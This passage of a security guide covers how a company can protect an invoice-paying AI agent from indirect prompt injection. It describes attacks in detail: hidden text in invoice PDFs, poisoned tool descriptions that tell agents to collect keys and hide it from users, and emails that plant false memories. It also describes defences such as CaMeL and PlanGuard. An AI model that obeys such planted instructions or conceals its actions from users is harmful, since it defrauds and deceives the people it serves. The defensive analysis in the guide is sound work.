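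Rashidi recommends cleaning at least the first tool result, where 12 of the 18 successful attacks occurred, and also the second for tasks that involve reading files. That advice doesn't apply to the invoice agent, because it always looks up the order and the supplier record before it pays, so an attacker who plants text in the record can count on the agent reading it. Rashidi makes a similar point about attackers who know the order of the tools, and found that attacks at the second position succeeded in three of the four file scenarios.

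The choice of model mattered more than the text's position. Claude Haiku 4.5 never obeyed the text at any position. But in 9 of the 20 runs with text in the first result, it called no tools, so it never saw the text. An accounts department could not use an agent that answers without opening the invoice. In the other 11 runs it called tools and still did not obey, which is better evidence of resistance, but the sample is small.

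In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) compare kinds of source instead of positions. They installed OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own machine, on a real server with live test accounts for email, chat and a cryptocurrency wallet. They ran 169 attacks against each of five models, with goals such as forwarding a summary of the inbox or transferring cryptocurrency.

| Where the attacker's text was | Attacks per model | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
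|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats | 15 | 100% | 100% |
| Links to code repositories | 4 | 50% | 100% |
| Files on the agent's machine | 50 | 0% | 50% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 20% |
| Public tutorial pages | 50 | 0% | 20% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall rate, 10.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro the highest, 29.6%. Labs have since released newer models, so the differences between sources are more useful than the overall rates.

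The group chat result is probably due to how OpenClaw labeled messages. It passed messages from any group member to the model with the role "user", the same role as its owner's requests, while it gave other tools' output a separate role. The model therefore received a stranger's instructions as if they came from the owner. The comparison with emails is imperfect, because the chat attacks were direct requests and the email attacks used ten kinds of disguise. Still, a company can check in an afternoon how its own software labels each source, and LivePI's results are a good reason to do so.

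Email attacks succeeded less often, but the 2% success rate against Claude Opus 4.6 represents one success in 50 attempts, and a fraudster can easily send 50 emails.

### How much of this criminals are doing

The invoice campaign that Sublime Security observed in October 2026 is one sign that criminals are interested in email agents. Evidence from the web is broader because anyone can search the web.

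*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 planted instructions on 11,700 pages, or about one page in 100,000. Many were planted for reasons other than theft, such as keeping AI crawlers away from a site's content or improving the site owner's reputation. Google searched an archive that collects 2 to 3 billion pages a month and found a similar mixture of pranks, self-promotion and a few crude attempts to steal data or delete files. Malicious instructions made up a small share of what Google found, but that share grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google saw few of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published the year before.

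Later reports describe attempts to make money. In July 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments. By August, criminals were developing tools for such attacks, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

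These counts measure attempts and give little indication of how many agents obeyed. They also exclude private inboxes, which matter more to an accounts department than the web does. The rate of one page in 100,000 is a poor estimate of the risk from a company's invoices, because criminals who want money will write to the people who pay bills.

### Five ways to restrict what the agent reads

Excluding a source is the most reliable choice, because its text never enters the context. The invoice agent doesn't need to open web pages or follow links in emails, and it could ignore mail from any address that isn't on file. But the agent also loses any useful information in the sources it excludes. A new supplier's first invoice would have to wait for a clerk, as would an invoice from an existing supplier's new address. Exclusion fails when outside text gets in through a source that looks internal,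 as with the supplier portal or the sales enquiry form in the ForcedLeak attack.

When an agent needs only some of the information in a source, the company can extract it into fixed fields. For an invoice, a program passes on only details such as the supplier number, amount and date, each in a set format. A field that accepts only a date can't carry a written instruction. If the program itself uses a language model to read the page, that model should have no tools, because it will be exposed to the attacker's text. The agent won't see anything that doesn't fit a field, such as a note that half the goods will arrive late. False values in the right format, such as a thief's account number, will still get through. Even one free-text field, such as a description, can let an attacker's instructions reach the agent, as the test on Bunq's assistant showed.

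Labelling provenance means marking each piece of text with its source. Reddy and Gujral suggest wrapping outside text in tags and instructing the model never to carry out commands inside them. This loses no information and causes almost no delay, so there is little reason not to do it. But the model may follow the commands anyway, and probes built by Ye and colleagues suggest that models rely more on how a text sounds than on its label. Labels are more dependable when ordinary software acts on them, for example by refusing to put outside mail and internal files in the same context. But software can also mislabel text, as OpenClaw did with group chats.

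A filter examines incoming text and blocks whatever looks like an attack. Filters must handle widely varied wording, and Ravia notes that good collections of real attacks for training them are scarce. Rashidi tested four styles of wording on GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs of each. A commanding notice about a system update succeeded in 60% of runs, and a claim that the agent was now in a special relay mode succeeded in 75%. A plain note with no urgency succeeded in 25%. The differences could be due to chance, but a filter that looks for words like "override" would still miss the plain note. Attackers can also reword a message until it passes the filter.

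Filters also flag harmless text. When Google searched the web for typical attack phrases, most of the hits were harmless, often articles about prompt injection. Google had to add a language model to judge the intent of each passage, and then people to check the results. In an accounts inbox, the false alarms would include honest suppliers who write "please update your records", and each one delays a payment until someone checks it. The rules also need constant revision. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

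Zhao and colleagues got better results by combining a filter with a program that checks each tool call before it runs. With GPT-5.3-Codex, none of the attacks in LivePI reached its goal, and the defence interrupted only 9 of 899 tool calls in a separate set of ordinary tasks. However, they had written seven of the rules for this setup. The filter also only raised warnings while the checking program made the decisions, so the result is little evidence of what a filter can do alone.

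The last choice is to clean the content by removing the suspicious parts. The simplest method is a program that deletes whatever a human reader would not see. That would remove many of the instructions planted on the web today, as Khodayari and colleagues found about 70% of them in parts of the page that browsers don't display, such as comments and metadata. But cleaning can go too far if the program flattens everything to plain text, because that removes clues that help the model tell a heading from a comment. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, Khodayari and colleagues found that some smaller models obeyed planted instructions up to 8% of the time when given a page as plain text, and that models obeyed less often when the page kept its structure.

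*AgentSentry* is a more elaborate kind of cleaning. Before the agent acts, it restores the saved context and reruns the model with the tool result altered, without executing anything. If the proposed action depends on the suspicious content, AgentSentry removes the instructions from that content, keeps the facts and lets the agent continue. Zhang and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks with planted attacks. They recorded no successful attacks, and the agents still completed 76% of their tasks while under attack. The system wrongly intervened in 2% to 5% of harmless cases, which would mean 20 to 50 false alarms a month for a company processing 1,000 invoices. The extra model runs also add cost and delay at each check.

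Invoices would probably be hard for this method because it looks for actions that depend on outside content, and paying a bill always depends on such content. An honest notice of a new bank account and a forged one would have the same effect on the agent.

None of the five announces its own failure, so somebody has to watch for indirect signs.

| Choice | Signs that it is failing |
|---|---|
| Exclude the source | Staff paste blocked material into messages the agent can read. Suppliers complain about unanswered mail. The log shows text from a source that is off the list. |
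| Extract fixed fields | The program rejects more invoices than before. Text fields get longer. Spot checks find values that differ from the page. |
| Label provenance | Tool calls contain addresses or account numbers that appear only in outside text. The agent obeys a harmless instruction planted as a test. |
| Filter | Staff release nearly everything it holds back. Known attacks pass in routine tests. The share of blocked mail changes sharply for no clear reason. |
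| Clean the content | The agent asks for facts that were in the original. More invoices fail to match their orders. Test instructions survive. |

### What this means for invoice attachments

For invoices, fixed fields should do most of the work, because a payment needs only a handful of facts. The company could handle each message as follows:

1. The mailbox tool returns one message per run, and only from addresses on the supplier file. Other mail goes to a clerk.
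2. A program turns each page of the PDF into an image and reads the text from the image. White type on a white background leaves nothing to read, so the hidden paragraph disappears, along with comments and metadata.
3. The program fills in six fields: supplier number, invoice number, order number, amount, due date and account number. Suppliers make up their own invoice numbers, so the program accepts at most 20 letters and digits there, which leaves no room for an instruction.
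4. The agent receives the six fields, with a label that identifies the message they came from. It never sees the email's text or the PDF.
5. If the message contains anything else of substance, such as a credit note, a complaint or a change of bank, the program sends it to a clerk.

An attacker could print the bank notice in ordinary black type. The new account number might then reach the sixth field, but the sentence asking for an update would not. The agent would find that the number doesn't match the record, and its instructions should tell it to stop and pass the invoice on.

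This creates extra work for the clerks. If 50 of the 1,000 invoices don't fit the fields and each takes six minutes, the clerks will need five hours a month to handle them. Some of those 50 will be honest invoices on which the program misread a digit. Once free text no longer reaches the agent, a filter adds little protection for it. The filter may still be worth running on the original emails as an alarm, because the clerks now read the messages that the agent doesn't, and a burst of planted instructions would be a sign that someone is targeting the company.

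The other four results need the same treatment as the first. The supplier lookup can return the account number and contact address but leave out the delivery notes, where a supplier could write anything. The order search can return the price and quantity, and the payment and email tools can return codes.

These measures don't stop the attack through the supplier portal, which needs only a false account number in the right field. They also don't reduce the agent's authority, so it can still change bank details and schedule payments if some text gets through.

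## Protect how the agent chooses its next step

An invoice agent that receives only six fields from each invoice still reads plenty of other text before it chooses a tool. Its context always holds the task and the tool descriptions, and may also hold skills (files of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of job), notes saved on earlier runs, and messages from other agents. The company's software presents most of this text as guidance on how to work, so the model is likely to follow it. An outsider who can add to or change any of this text can influence payments without sending an invoice.

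### Tool descriptions that carry instructions

The company in the example wrote its own six tool descriptions. Many companies also connect their agents to other people's tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving agents access to tools and data sources. The tool provider runs a program called a server. When the agent's software connects to the server, it retrieves the server's descriptions of its tools and adds them to the model's context. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) points out that a malicious server can therefore steer the model before the agent has called any of the server's tools.

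CrowdStrike's *How Agentic Tool Chain Attacks Threaten AI Agent Security* (2026) illustrates tool poisoning with a tool that adds two numbers. The tool's description includes an instruction to read a private key file first and pass the contents along in an extra argument. The tool returns the correct sum, and a scan of its code finds nothing wrong. Because the model reads all the descriptions together, one tool's description can also change how the agent uses another. In a second example, the description of a tool for calculating metrics includes an instruction to copy an outside address on any report the agent emails, and the agent does so with the company's own, carefully reviewed email tool. A poisoned currency converter could influence the invoice agent's payments in the same way.

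Reviewing a tool's description once is not enough, because the provider can change it later. Microsoft (2026) describes how this could happen to a finance team whose agent uses an outside service to check suppliers' bank details. After the team approves the service, an update keeps the tool's name and summary but adds an instruction to its description, telling the agent to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to each check. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent sends out the invoice summary with the check, and the analyst sees a normal answer. Microsoft presents this as a pattern of attack and names no victim.

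### Deadbugz, a server that changes after three calls

In August 2026, researchers at the security company Pillar found someone distributing a server of this kind. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes the server's two harmless-looking tools, one for formatting text and one for summarising it. After a client's third call, the server returns different tool descriptions, with instructions for the agent to look for passwords and access keys on the user's machine and hide this from the user. The researchers read the server's public source code, then sent it three harmless requests and watched the descriptions change.

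The distributor used GitHub, where anyone can propose a change to a public software project. One account proposed 23 changes to unrelated projects within 74 minutes. Seventeen would have added the server to a project's configuration, four pointed to a hidden script on the developer's machine, and two were directory listings. When Pillar reviewed them, 19 were closed, four were open, and no project had merged any through GitHub. Fogel reports a working attack and an attempt to spread it, but no victims.

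Because of the delay, a reviewer who tries a new tool once or twice won't see the malicious descriptions. An invoice agent that used such a tool once per invoice would get them after its third invoice, probably within an hour of going live.

Fogel recommends storing a fingerprint of each description at approval, meaning a short code that changes if any character changes. The agent's software compares fingerprints whenever it fetches the list, and holds back a changed tool until someone approves it again. The check takes almost no effort, and it would catch both Deadbugz and the change in Microsoft's scenario. It won't catch a tool that changes its behaviour but keeps its description. Fogel recalls a counterfeit connector for the Postmark mail service that gained users in 2025 before an update made it secretly copy outgoing email. A program can do that without altering its description. CrowdStrike's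 advice to keep each tool at a fixed version and approve every upgrade covers this case, provided that the company runs the tool itself rather than calling it on the provider's machine.

Skills need the same control. They consist of instructions, so a company should treat a downloaded skill like a change to the system prompt.

### A false memory planted by one email

To poison a tool, an attacker needs some control over that tool. To poison an agent's memory, an email may be enough. Many agents keep notes between runs, in text files or a database, and their software loads some of those notes into later contexts. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists four ways for text to get into memory:

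- someone asks the agent to save a note
- the system prompt tells the agent to save notes
- the software condenses a long context into a summary
- the agent turns a past job into a procedure for next time

Once an outsider's text is in the notes, it looks like something the agent learned.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, tested what an attacker can do with a single email, without access to the agent or its replies. An attack counted as successful only if the agent saved a false memory, did not reveal this to the user, and acted on the memory in a later session. The researchers built a stand-in for a typical agent and trained a model to write the emails, rewarding it when the stand-in saved the memory without revealing it. They then sent the emails through a real mail server to inboxes that also held ordinary messages.

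In 56 test cases not used in training, the attack succeeded 49 times (87.5%) against OpenClaw running on GPT-5.4 and 40 times (71.4%) against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK and running on Sonnet 4.6. It still worked against several published defences. The researchers assumed that users see neither the tool calls nor the memory files, which is realistic for a personal assistant. But an accounts department that logs every tool call could notice the write to memory if someone looked for it.

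Commercial products have had the same weakness. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* covers since-patched flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot that combined memory with data theft. Microsoft (2026) describes a version with an extra delay. The assistant reads a malicious document and does nothing unusual, so someone who checked that conversation would find nothing wrong. Days later, an ordinary message in an unrelated conversation triggers the document's instructions, and the assistant alters its memory.

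Microsoft's approach is to scan text for injections before saving it as a memory, and to check whether each explicit save fits the user's task. These checks help but leave gaps. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes planting false memories in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and reports that defences based on prompting worked inconsistently across models.

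Suppose the invoice agent read whole emails and kept notes. A fraudster's email could lead it to record a false note that a clerk had confirmed a supplier's new bank account by phone. Three weeks later, an invoice arrives with that account number. The number doesn't match the supplier's record, and the agent has been instructed to stop in such cases. But it finds the note and treats the account as already confirmed, so it updates the record and pays the invoice.

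The simplest protection is to give this agent no free-text memory. The facts it needs from one month to the next, such as orders and past payments, are already in the company's databases, and each run can start with a fresh context. If the accounts team wants the agent to use notes, a clerk should write or approve each one, and each note should include its source and an expiry date.

### Messages from other agents

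A purchasing agent might tell the invoice agent that an order has gone up from $4,200 to $9,200. The increase could be real, but the purchasing agent reads suppliers' quotes, and an injection in a quote could let a supplier send messages to the invoice agent through one of the company's own systems. An agent can also pass on a request without saying who made it. In the test by Zhou and colleagues in which a takeover memo was leaked, the office assistant asked a private agent for the figures without mentioning who wanted them.

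A safe rule is to trust a message from another agent no more than the least trusted text that agent has read. When the invoice agent gets a message from the purchasing agent, it can look up the order again and take the price from the purchasing system. This works only if the purchasing agent can't alter orders by itself. If it can, outsiders could change orders through the text it reads, and the stage map needs to show that they can affect purchase orders.

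An attack can spread further when agents share components. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that private memory limits how far a poisoned note can spread, while a shared store or a single program that writes summaries for a whole fleet can affect many agents at once. CrowdStrike makes the same point about an MCP server that many agents use.

### Fix the plan before reading the mail

Controls on descriptions, notes and messages keep bad guidance out of the planning step, but the agent still has to read the invoices. Several designs prevent what it reads during the task from changing the plan.

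The most basic approach is plan-then-execute. The model lists all its tool calls from the user's request alone, and software runs them without letting any result add to the list. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes the plan as immutable once execution starts. If asked to process new invoices, the model would plan to read the mailbox, look up the order and the supplier, schedule the payment and send a confirmation. The hidden paragraph in the PDF contains an instruction to change bank details, but the software doesn't make that call because it isn't in the plan.

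However, the amount and the text of the confirmation still depend on the email. *SPA* (2026) notes that the part of the system that carries out a step may process untrusted data, which allows attacks that alter only the arguments of a tool call.

The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, splits the work between two models. One plans and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. The other is quarantined: it reads that text and has no tools. It answers narrow questions, such as what amount is due on an invoice, and software stores each answer under a name. The planning model can then write "pay the amount from the invoice" without seeing the amount.

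According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), this split stops injected tool calls but doesn't protect the values the plan uses. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the example of a quarantined model that only drafts a reply. An attacker could still get it to encode private data in the draft or include a new injection aimed at the recipient's assistant.

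### CaMeL: check where each value came from

Google DeepMind designed CaMeL to deal with those corrupted values. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The program contains every tool call, condition and loop that the task needs.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It calls the tools, and it calls a quarantined model whenever the program needs something extracted from text.
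3. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. The tags stay with the value as the program uses it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that looks at the tool, the arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar program that sends an email. The quarantined model extracts the recipient's address from an untrusted message, and the address is still marked as untrusted when the program passes it to the email tool.

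An attacker could exploit this request to the invoice agent: "Process this week's invoices and bring the supplier records up to date." The privileged model writes a program before the agent opens the mailbox. For each message, the program gets the invoice's fields from the quarantined model and looks up the order and the supplier record. If the account number on the invoice differs from the one on record, the program calls the bank-details tool with the invoice's number. It then pays the invoice.

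The PDF with the hidden paragraph arrives, and the quarantined model returns the thief's account number. The interpreter tags it as coming from an outside email. A sensible set of policies would treat the values in the program like this:

| Value | Source | What the program may do with it | What the policy denies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account number on the invoice | Outside email | Compare it with the record, show it to a clerk | Writing it to the supplier record |
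| Amount on the invoice | Outside email | Compare it with the order, show it to a clerk | Using it as the payment amount |
| Amount on the order | Purchasing staff | Use it as the payment amount | Nothing in this task |
| Account on file, entered by staff | Accounts staff | Pay into it | Nothing in this task |
| Account on file, entered through the portal | Supplier | Show it to a clerk | Paying into it before someone confirms it |

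When the program reaches the bank-details tool, the policy requires an account number that came from accounts staff. This one came from an email, so the interpreter refuses the call. A clerk sees that the account on the invoice differs from the one on record. No model had to judge whether the paragraph was an attack, and the interpreter would also refuse a change based on an honest notice from a supplier that had changed banks.

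The clerk's screen should show the source next to the number, so that the clerk doesn't take the thief's account for the real one.

The last two rows depend on the stage map, because a company that overlooked the supplier portal would tag every account on file as trusted. *Trident* (2026), which builds on the same ideas, makes the safer assumption that every source is untrusted until an administrator declares that no attacker can write to it. It also treats whatever an agent wrote during an earlier task as untrusted, so a poisoned note can't be tagged as trusted in a later task.

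### What gets past the tags

Tags describe values, but an attacker can also exploit the program's decisions. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that tags that follow data but not control flow are not enough for every plan. In the invoice program, the payment depends on whether the invoice matches the order. A supplier who sends a matching invoice twice could trigger two payments, each with a trusted amount and account. To prevent this, the purchasing system has to mark the order as paid, and the program has to check for that mark before paying.

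CaMeL's policies also apply to only one tool call at a time. CaMeLoT adds a check of the whole program before it runs, which can enforce rules about order, such as "never pay before reading the supplier record." If the program could break a rule, the checker returns an example of how, and the privileged model uses it to repair the program. Because this happens before any tool runs, there is no partly completed work to undo.

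Refusals can also leak information. According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, an attacker who sees the arguments of a refused call may learn private data from them, but seeing only the tool's name is harmless. The invoice agent's emails to suppliers should therefore never explain why it held a payment. Dehghantanha adds that CaMeL relies on correctly written policies and a trustworthy request, and that several permitted data flows may cause harm together.

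Fixing the plan early also doesn't protect against a poisoned tool description if the planning model reads it. *SPA* discusses ACE, a system that addresses this by planning with abstract tools, such as "something that schedules a payment", which it derives from the user's request alone. It then matches these to the installed tools. If no installed tool fits, or the request is too vague, the task stops. For a company with a handful of tools, fingerprinting the descriptions is easier.

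### AgentSys and PlanGuard

CaMeL needs the whole plan at the start, but two systems from 2026 let the agent keep choosing its next step as it works.

AgentSys isolates the agent's context during a run but doesn't protect notes saved between runs. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks on an undefended agent succeeded more often when the attacker's instruction entered the context earlier. In tasks with four tool calls, attacks succeeded 61% of the time when the instruction arrived in the first tool result and 15% when it arrived in the second.

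In AgentSys, the main agent specifies the fields it needs before each tool call, such as a name and an email address. A temporary worker agent reads the raw result in a separate context and returns those fields, and the software then discards the worker's context. If the worker tries to call a tool that changes something, another model checks the call against the user's request without seeing any tool results. If that model rejects the call, the system strips instruction-like text from the result and the worker tries again, up to a limit.

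Isolation alone cut attack success from 31% to 2.2%, and the full system cut it to 0.8%. But the software checks only that the worker's answer is in a valid data format, so a text field can still carry an instruction to the main agent. When Wen and colleagues attacked this channel with a model that kept refining its injections, success rose to 2.1% overall and to 6.9% on banking tasks, the ones most like paying invoices.

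PlanGuard leaves the agent as it is and checks its tool calls. Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, use a separate planner that sees only the user's instruction and the tool definitions, and lists the calls that the task should need. The agent then works normally, reading everything. Its software compares each call with the list:

- If the tool and the arguments both match, the call runs.
- If the tool isn't on the list, the software blocks the call.
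- If the tool is on the list but the arguments differ, another model judges whether the difference is innocent.

The last check makes the system usable. Without it, PlanGuard raised false alarms in 27% of harmless cases in one half of the test and 38% in the other, often because two models wrote the same date differently. Adding the check reduced the overall false alarm rate to 1.5%.

PlanGuard stopped every attack in Gong and Deng's test, but the benchmark they used, InjecAgent, suited it. As *Trident* points out, the attacker's goals in InjecAgent have nothing to do with the user's task, so the attack tends to need a tool that isn't on the list. PlanGuard would block the call to change bank details in the same way. An inflated payment is harder to catch, which Gong and Deng acknowledge with the example instruction "Pay the bill in the email." The planner can infer from this instruction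 that a payment should happen, but not the correct amount. The model that judges the difference also reads the agent's stated reasoning, which the agent wrote after reading the attacker's text.

### Tasks completed, attacks stopped and extra cost

The figures in the table below come from the AgentDojo and InjecAgent benchmarks. The table uses DRIFT for plan-then-execute, a version that allows some extra calls after a check, and FIDES for the quarantined reader, a version that adds labels to the values. Figures in brackets are for the same agent without a defence.

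| Defence | Model | Tasks completed when not under attack | Attack success rate | Cost compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | GPT-4o mini | 58% (64%) | 1.3% (31%) | 2.9 times the tokens |
| FIDES | GPT-4.1 | 26% (83%) | 0.1% (34%) | 2.1 times the price |
| CaMeL | GPT-4o mini | 30% (64%) | 0% (31%) | 7.4 times the tokens |
| CaMeL | GPT-4.1 | 42% (83%) | 0% (34%) | 2.8 times the price |
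| AgentSys | GPT-4o mini | 64% (64%) | 0.8% (31%) | 4.0 times the tokens |
| PlanGuard | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Not measured | 0% (73%) | Up to two kinds of extra model call, not priced |

Wen and colleagues ran their tests on GPT-4o mini, and *Trident* reports tests on GPT-4.1. Both teams were promoting their own designs, so CaMeL's results should be read with some caution. Still, the teams worked separately, and both found that CaMeL stopped every attack and roughly halved the number of completed tasks. PlanGuard's starting rate of 73% is high because Gong and Deng told the agent to obey any command in a tool result, so that the model's existing resistance to such commands wouldn't hide the effect of the defence.

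These models are old by late 2026, and newer ones resist standard attacks much better. In the *Trident* tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with no defence resisted all 909 AgentDojo attacks. Adding CaMeL therefore prevented no additional attacks, and it cut completed tasks from 87% to 46%. In a harder test, where the injection sat inside text the task depended on, 13% of attacks succeeded against the same undefended model. The case for CaMeL is that its interpreter's refusals don't depend on how well the model resists attacks.

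CaMeL adds little direct cost for invoices. At the GPT-4.1 prices, an average run cost $0.034 with CaMeL and $0.012 without it, a difference of $22 a month for 1,000 runs. Unfinished tasks would cost far more, since each one goes to a clerk. But AgentDojo's tasks vary, while invoices follow the same steps every time, so the company's developers can write the program once, test it, and use a model only to read the documents. This system keeps the tags and policies but doesn't need a model to plan the steps. That makes it less of an agent, which is probably better for routine invoices.

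### False figures and tasks that need replanning

None of these defences can verify that a statement is true. If a supplier bills for 500 boxes but delivered 400, the quarantined model correctly extracts 500. The policy in the invoice example avoids part of the problem by paying the amount on the order. An electricity bill has no order, so the only amount to go by is the one the supplier wrote. *Trident* caps this kind of payment, but with a $5,000 cap, a supplier owed $4,200 could still collect $800 too much.

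An agent can't plan some tasks in advance. *Trident* gives the example of a manager who forwards a caterer's email containing an invoice and a few requests, and asks the agent to take care of everything. The agent can only learn what needs doing by reading the email. The paper's benchmark, ReplanInject, has 45 tasks that require reading untrusted text, and in 43 of them the text determines part of the plan. With GPT-4.1, CaMeL completed 7% of these tasks when nobody was attacking. It failed most often by refusing a harmless call because the call depended on untrusted data.

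Trident lets a limited amount of information from such text reach the planning model. The planner can send the quarantined model only questions with a fixed set of answers, and the software counts each answer against a budget measured in bits. A question with k possible answers uses log₂ k bits, so checking whether an email contains an invoice uses 1 bit, and identifying which of three suppliers sent it uses about 1.6. A second budget covers signals such as whether a call succeeded. If the two budgets are β and σ, an attacker who can write anything in the email can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) courses of action for the agent, with everything else held fixed.

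A total of 3 bits allows 8 courses of action, few enough for someone to check them all. But typical ReplanInject runs used at least 24 bits, which allows more than 16 million. The budgets were also too high to stop anything in the main tests. *Trident* credits its results to keeping raw text from the planner, its policies, and a user who reviewed doubtful calls.

Those results are good for such open-ended tasks. Across four models, Trident completed 54% to 74% of the tasks while under attack. No attacks succeeded when the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's call, but up to 4.8% succeeded when the user approved every request. With GPT-4.1, a run on AgentDojo with Trident cost about ten times as much as a run with no defence. Trident completed only 22% to 41% of the attacked tasks when the email determined which actions to take.

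The hardest requests hand over the whole decision, such as "Do what this email says." *Trident* concludes that no policy can always separate the user's intent from the attacker's here, because the user expressed no intent beyond the email. An accounts team will get mail like this, for example from a supplier who disputes a credit note, asks for early payment and wants a different contact on file. The program for routine invoices should pass such an email to a clerk. If an agent helps, it can look things up and draft a reply, but it shouldn't have the payment or bank-details tools.

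## Limit what the agent's tools can do

Some planted text will get past the controls on what the invoice agent reads and how it plans. The damage then depends on what its tools can do. The model only writes requests, so a payment goes through only if ordinary software accepts the request and the login used for it has permission to pay.

### Whose credentials a tool call uses

When a tool contacts the bank or the supplier database, it has to log in with credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that prove who is calling. The company can give the invoice agent a clerk's login, a service account that several programs share, or its own identity.

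| Credentials | What a hijacked agent can reach | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk's login | Everything the clerk can open, including mail, shared files and other finance systems | The clerk made the payment |
| A shared service account | Everything that any of the programs needs, such as payroll data | The shared account made the payment, but not which program used it |
| The agent's own identity | Only what the company granted to this agent | The invoice agent made the payment |

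Browser agents usually work with the user's login. ThaiCERT's *Chrome Extension “Claude” Poses Security Risks* (2026) reports a warning from Zenity Labs that Anthropic's browser extension stays logged in, so Claude can reach Google Drive, Slack and internal company tools under the user's identity. If the log records only the user's name, an investigator can't tell the user's actions from the agent's.

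When an agent serves many people, one advantage of using the login of the person asking is that the agent can't retrieve what that person isn't allowed to see. In the test by Zhou and colleagues, an office assistant used its own access to get a takeover memo for someone who had no access to it. The request would have failed with that person's login. A shared assistant should therefore take an action only when both it and the person asking have permission for it. The invoice agent should have its own identity, because nobody asks for each invoice payment individually.

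Sharing accounts between agents is convenient but has few other advantages. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that attackers can steal keys that are shared between agents or never changed. The May 2026 guidance recommends giving each agent its own keys, keeping a register of approved agents, and refusing any key that isn't on the register. The company can then shut off one hijacked agent without stopping the rest.

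Even when an agent has its own identity, the log shows which agent acted but not why. Each entry should also record the message the agent was processing and the person or schedule that started the run. An investigator who finds one poisoned invoice can then find every action that followed it.

### How a minor tool can lead to payments

The same guidance describes a hypothetical company whose agent handles purchasing approvals and messages to suppliers. To avoid friction, the company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. Other agents gradually come to trust its output. An attacker then takes over a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and, through carefully worded requests, uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. These actions trigger no alarms and look normal in the log because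 a trusted agent carried them out.

Suppose the low-risk tool is a currency converter. It has no access to money, but its output can influence the agent's other calls. If the converter also runs in the same process as the agent and can read the same keys, an attacker who controls it can use those keys directly, without going through the model. A company that rates each tool only by its function will underestimate the converter's risk.

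Separate credentials for each tool would keep the bank's key away from the converter, but the converter's text could still steer the agent, so the company also has to reduce what the agent can do with its other tools. The Australian Signals Directorate goes further, saying that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The invoice agent's work with its original six tools is clearly not in that category.

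### Claude for Chrome: check who asked

Permission checks also fail if the software misidentifies the source of a request. Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, lets Claude act in the user's browser. In July 2026, Manifold Security reported that other extensions could start some of its tasks. The Hacker News (2026) unpacked the extension's code and confirmed this.

The security company LayerX had already found a related flaw in the extension in April. The extension accepted commands from any script running on Claude's website because it checked which site a command came from but not which script sent it. Another extension could therefore give Claude any instruction. Anthropic responded in May by limiting outside callers to nine fixed tasks. Three are practice exercises, three work with DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow, and three read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar.

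A click on the website starts one of these tasks. Browsers mark whether a click came from a person or a script, but Claude for Chrome didn't check the mark, so any extension that could run a script on the site could fake a click and start a task. By default, the user still had to approve the task, but in "Act without asking" mode it ran without approval. Manifold rated the flaw's severity at 7.7 out of 10 by default and 9.6 in that mode. The tasks aren't limited to reading data, since one modifies sales leads in Salesforce, according to TechRadar.

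The flaw was in the extension's code, so it worked the same way whichever Claude model the user chose. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* points out that the May fix limited the possible requests but did not change who could make them. The fix reduced the damage, since an attacker could no longer write the instructions. But Anthropic had not released a fix for the fake clicks by 14 July, almost eight weeks after Manifold reported them. It had closed Manifold's report, saying it was already tracking the problem under LayerX's.

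A similar weakness affected Dispatch, a feature for sending tasks from a phone to Claude Desktop, an agent that can run commands on the user's computer. *ThisBash Escape* (Weizman, November 2026) reported that Dispatch also accepted instructions from any signed-in session on Claude's website. In the test, a script on the site posed as the user, sent four prompts and clicked the approval buttons. Claude Desktop then installed a package that ran code on the computer. Weizman concludes that a signed-in session does not prove that the user authorised a command. The researchers reported no real attacks, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026). They said Anthropic planned to retire Dispatch by the end of October, but according to its help page in early November, existing users could still keep it.

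The invoice agent's payment tool should accept a call only if it comes from the agent's own identity, during a run that the accounts system started, and for an invoice in that run. A clerk's open browser session shouldn't be enough. Cryptographic signatures on commands, which the Australian Signals Directorate recommends, let the tool check these conditions. They stop forged requests but not prompt injection, because the agent itself sends the injected request.

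### Eight controls, in order

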